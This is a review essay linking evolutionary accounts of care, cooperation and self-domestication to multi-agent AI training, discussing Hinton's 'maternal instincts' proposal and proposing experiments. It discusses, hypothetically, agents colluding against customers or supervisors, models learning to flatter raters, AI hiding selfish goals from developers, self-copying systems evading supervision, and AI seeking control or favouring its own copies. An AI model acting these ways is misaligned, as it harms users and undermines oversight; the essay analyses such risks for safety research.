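
*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that gathered plants on a grid. Each agent's small neural network stayed the same for life, and its offspring received a slightly altered copy. Parent and child were therefore almost identical, with relatedness (r) close to 1, so feeding a child should spread whenever the child gained more than the parent lost. No rule rewarded feeding others. When the researchers made it harder for infants to eat, move or get energy from food, agents fed others more and favoured their own offspring more strongly. The effect weakened when newborns appeared at random places instead of beside their parents.

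An agent that learns from its own reward has no such stake in anyone else's survival. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves this for learners whose rewards and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person. Changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't change how such a learner develops. Seeing another's condition may not be enough either. In an experiment described in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), agents had to keep their internal state in balance to survive. Those that could observe a partner's state, but whose own state was not linked to it, showed no care.

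So the force that produced care in evolution would not produce it in training unless a developer deliberately made one agent's reward depend on another's welfare. Evolved care is also selective. The simulated parents favoured their own offspring, and an AI system's closest equivalent to kin is another copy of itself. A system that acquired care in this way might look after its copies before people (again, the author's own parallel).

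### Why a shared reward is not enough

The theories mostly support using mixed-motive environments, although the argument's conclusion treats these as interchangeable with cooperative ones. In Wrangham's execution hypothesis, people became tolerant because groups killed their bullies. In Tomasello's account, foragers avoided partners who kept all the food, and in Hrdy's, carers chose which infants to help. In each case, individuals had conflicting interests. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so there are no cheats to punish and no agent needs to learn whom to trust.

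Marmosets are a partial exception, because they don't appear to punish helpers who do too little. Burkart and colleagues also think that shared care could transform human thinking only if the impulse to help was common throughout the population. A developer can make that impulse common among agents by training them all the same way. But the agents may later meet others with different training, and Piche and colleagues' models trained on a shared reward did badly against a selfish model.

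Leibo and colleagues point out that rivalry between groups is another way to align the interests of each group's members. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether such rivalry makes language models more cooperative. Six copies of a model, in two teams of three, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either player could end a match early. The researchers told the copies to seek the highest personal score, the highest team score or both. The table shows how team scoring changes the game.

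| Player's move | Other player's move | Player's own points | Team's total, if the other is a teammate | Team's lead, if the other is a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

For players who care only about their own points, this is the usual dilemma. Between teammates who care about the team's total, cooperating is always better, so it becomes a common-payoff game. If players care only about beating rival teams, a match against a rival is zero-sum and defecting is better.

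With two of the three models, Qwen3 and Phi4, repeated meetings combined with team rivalry produced more cooperation than either did alone, even on the first move with an unknown player. The third, Cogito, was especially cooperative under team rivalry alone, perhaps because it understood the game less well. These results are weaker evidence for rivalry than they seem, because the models never played their teammates under rivalry alone, whereas 6 of the 15 matches in the combined version were between teammates. The extra cooperation may therefore come from playing teammates. The models were also told whose points mattered and weren't trained, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry would give them lasting habits.

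### Agents that get along can still do harm

In Wrangham's theory, humans lost much of their reactive aggression but kept their proactive aggression. Similarly, training AI agents to get along could make them better at planning harm together, though this is an inference made in this report.

Suppose three agents divide 12 points by majority vote. If no two of them trust each other enough to make a deal, they may settle for 4 points each. If two of them learn to keep promises, they can cooperate better and vote themselves 6 each, leaving the third with nothing. The third party could be a customer or a human supervisor, and a reward shared only within the team would not count their loss.

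There seems to be no direct evidence that cooperative training has this effect. Agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating, which is not the same as plotting. Because of the risk, though, developers should also measure how a group of agents treats people and agents outside it. A test that counted only quarrels within the group would rate Wrangham's conspirators as peaceful, because they trust one another and stay calm.

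### Babies who please and models that flatter

If Hrdy is right, selection favoured infants who worked out what their carers liked. Hrdy and Burkart note that children flatter others by the age of three or four. They doubt that this eagerness to please makes people fair or generous, which they think depends more on circumstances and immediate goals. They cite an experiment in which adults imagined choosing a jury, and whether the adults preferred moral or immoral people depended strongly on which side they represented.

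Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, which puts a model in a position somewhat like the infant's (the comparison is the author's own). Suppose that raters give an honest answer 0.6 points on average. They give a flattering one 1 point if they don't notice the flattery and −1 if they do. If they notice it with probability q, flattery earns

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

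which is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.2. With these invented numbers, raters who miss more than four-fifths of the flattery teach the model to flatter.

Marmosets don't help more when others are watching, possibly because they can't picture how they appear to others. Humans can, and they care a great deal about their reputations. If this ability has a similar effect in AI, more capable models will be better at flattery, and fewer raters will notice it.

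An ancestral mother who misjudged a baby's health could waste years of effort, so she had good reason to look for signs that were hard to fake, such as body fat. The analogy with chatbots is limited because someone who rates a chatbot's advice may never find out whether it was good. Developers could bring the two cases closer by asking people to rate advice after they have seen how it turned out.

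### Who does the selecting?

Siberian foxes became tame because people chose which ones bred. In human self-domestication, people selected one another. AI training has elements of both kinds of selection.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that economic competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and make them selfish. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in success, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted them to be. Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so today's systems are domesticated. A system that copied itself without human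 supervision would be feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be very dangerous.

Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI. They also consider the objection that an intelligent system could work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. They reply that a system would have to be selfish already to do this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it shouldn't reassure developers much, because a system could acquire bad goals without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out other catastrophes involving deception.

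Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They point out that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, yet people use contraception, so training may likewise fail to give AI the goals its developers intend. One reply, from January 2026, is that training is more like breeding than natural selection, because developers choose both the environment and what to reward in it. On this view, dogs are an encouraging example. Training may even work better than breeding, because it adjusts a network directly instead of waiting for useful mutations, and because a language model can represent an idea such as human welfare, which no dog's genes contain.

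The reply shows that contraception is a poor guide to what training will do, but not that a model which understands human welfare will care about it. Dogs are also less intelligent than their owners, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems more intelligent than people.

Training agents together makes the comparison less reassuring. The developer sets the rewards, but an agent's success depends on how its partners respond. To that extent the agents domesticate one another, as people did in Wrangham's theory, learning to suit each other. Belyaev's foxes became friendly to people because people tested them by hand. Agents that deal only with other agents have no comparable reason to become considerate to us. The comparison with the foxes is also the author's own.

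### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts". According to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects intelligent agents to want to stay alive and gain control, and to get round any attempt to keep them submissive. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thinks an AI that cared about people as a mother cares about her baby would usually not want to lose that instinct. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to build such an AI.

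Other researchers soon responded:

- Fei-Fei Li, known for pioneering work in AI, called it the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.
- Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of instilling values.
- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the proposal as a simplified version of LeCun's own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun would build AI systems that can act only towards set goals and within fixed limits, including obedience to humans and empathy.

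Li's worry about agency is hard to dismiss. People might need to fire an AI, but TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton's remark that, unlike with an assistant, "you can't fire your mother". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the related danger that a caring AI could spoil people and make them passive. It also notes that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their work too.

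Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into shaping maternal instincts. But Hrdy and Burkart argue that human mothers are less unconditionally devoted than other ape mothers. In traditional societies, some mothers abandon newborns they consider defective, and even an experienced mother's commitment falters without support. Babies can win their mothers over, but people have no comparable way to win over an AI, and an AI would have no genetic reason to care about people.

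A marmoset helper, which gives food even to unrelated group members, seems a better model than a human mother (the author's own suggestion). Golden lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, show how a helper can avoid spoiling the young. At first, adults call youngsters to take food from their hands. Later, they call them to a place where prey is hiding and wait while the youngsters find and catch it.

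Balogh tried to build something like Hinton's proposal in a tiny simulated world. People ask for water, and the agent must bring it within two steps, replacing it first if it is poisoned. A "mother" network blocks harmful actions and trains the agent to judge which actions are acceptable. After the mother network is removed, a veto rules out unacceptable actions before the agent chooses among the rest.

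The veto holds even when the agent's other rewards grow very large, which a fixed penalty can't guarantee. If an agent loses 10 points for ignoring a thirsty person but can earn 11 by carrying on with its own task, it will ignore the person. In another small world, used to test both water and speech, agents with Balogh's protections caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

This demonstration is careful but leaves out the hardest parts of the problem. Balogh defined harm in advance, and the guarantees hold only if the agent knows what its actions will lead to. Balogh also has no general result on whether the agent would choose to keep its veto, and that choice was central to Hinton's hope. Hinton has since raised the same doubt, questioning in October 2026 whether a protective drive would last in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey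 Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

### Features worth testing

The biology is more useful as a source of experiments than as a reason to prefer one kind of game. The table lists five features that are important in the theories. To test one, researchers could train the same model with and without it, using equal computing power, and then evaluate both versions on the measurement shown and on unrelated problems that neither has seen. Without these controls, a gain might come from extra training or apply only to the game.

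| Feature | What it could look like in training | Measurement that would show it helped | Whose parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated partners | Agents meet the same partners an unknown number of times and can leave a bad one | More cooperation on the first move with a stranger, without larger losses to cheats | Tonini and Galke; the check on losses is the author's own |
| Reputation | Agents can ask about a new partner's past conduct, but some of the answers are false | Agents choose honest partners more often, and behave equally well when nobody keeps a record | Leibo and colleagues, who warn that agents may fake reputations; the test without records is the author's own |
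| Sanctions | Agents can pay to fine others, fairly or unfairly | Higher group reward after subtracting all fines, with most fines falling on real offenders | Hughes and colleagues; the check on fairness is the author's own |
| Dependants needing care | Some agents can't feed themselves at first and can never repay their helpers | More unrelated dependants survive, and they later manage without help | Taylor-Davies and colleagues for parents and offspring; the author's own for unrelated dependants |
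| Rivalry between groups | Teams compete, and members can change sides | Better teamwork with no more harm to bystanders or human supervisors | Leibo and colleagues and Tonini and Galke; the check on outsiders is the author's own |
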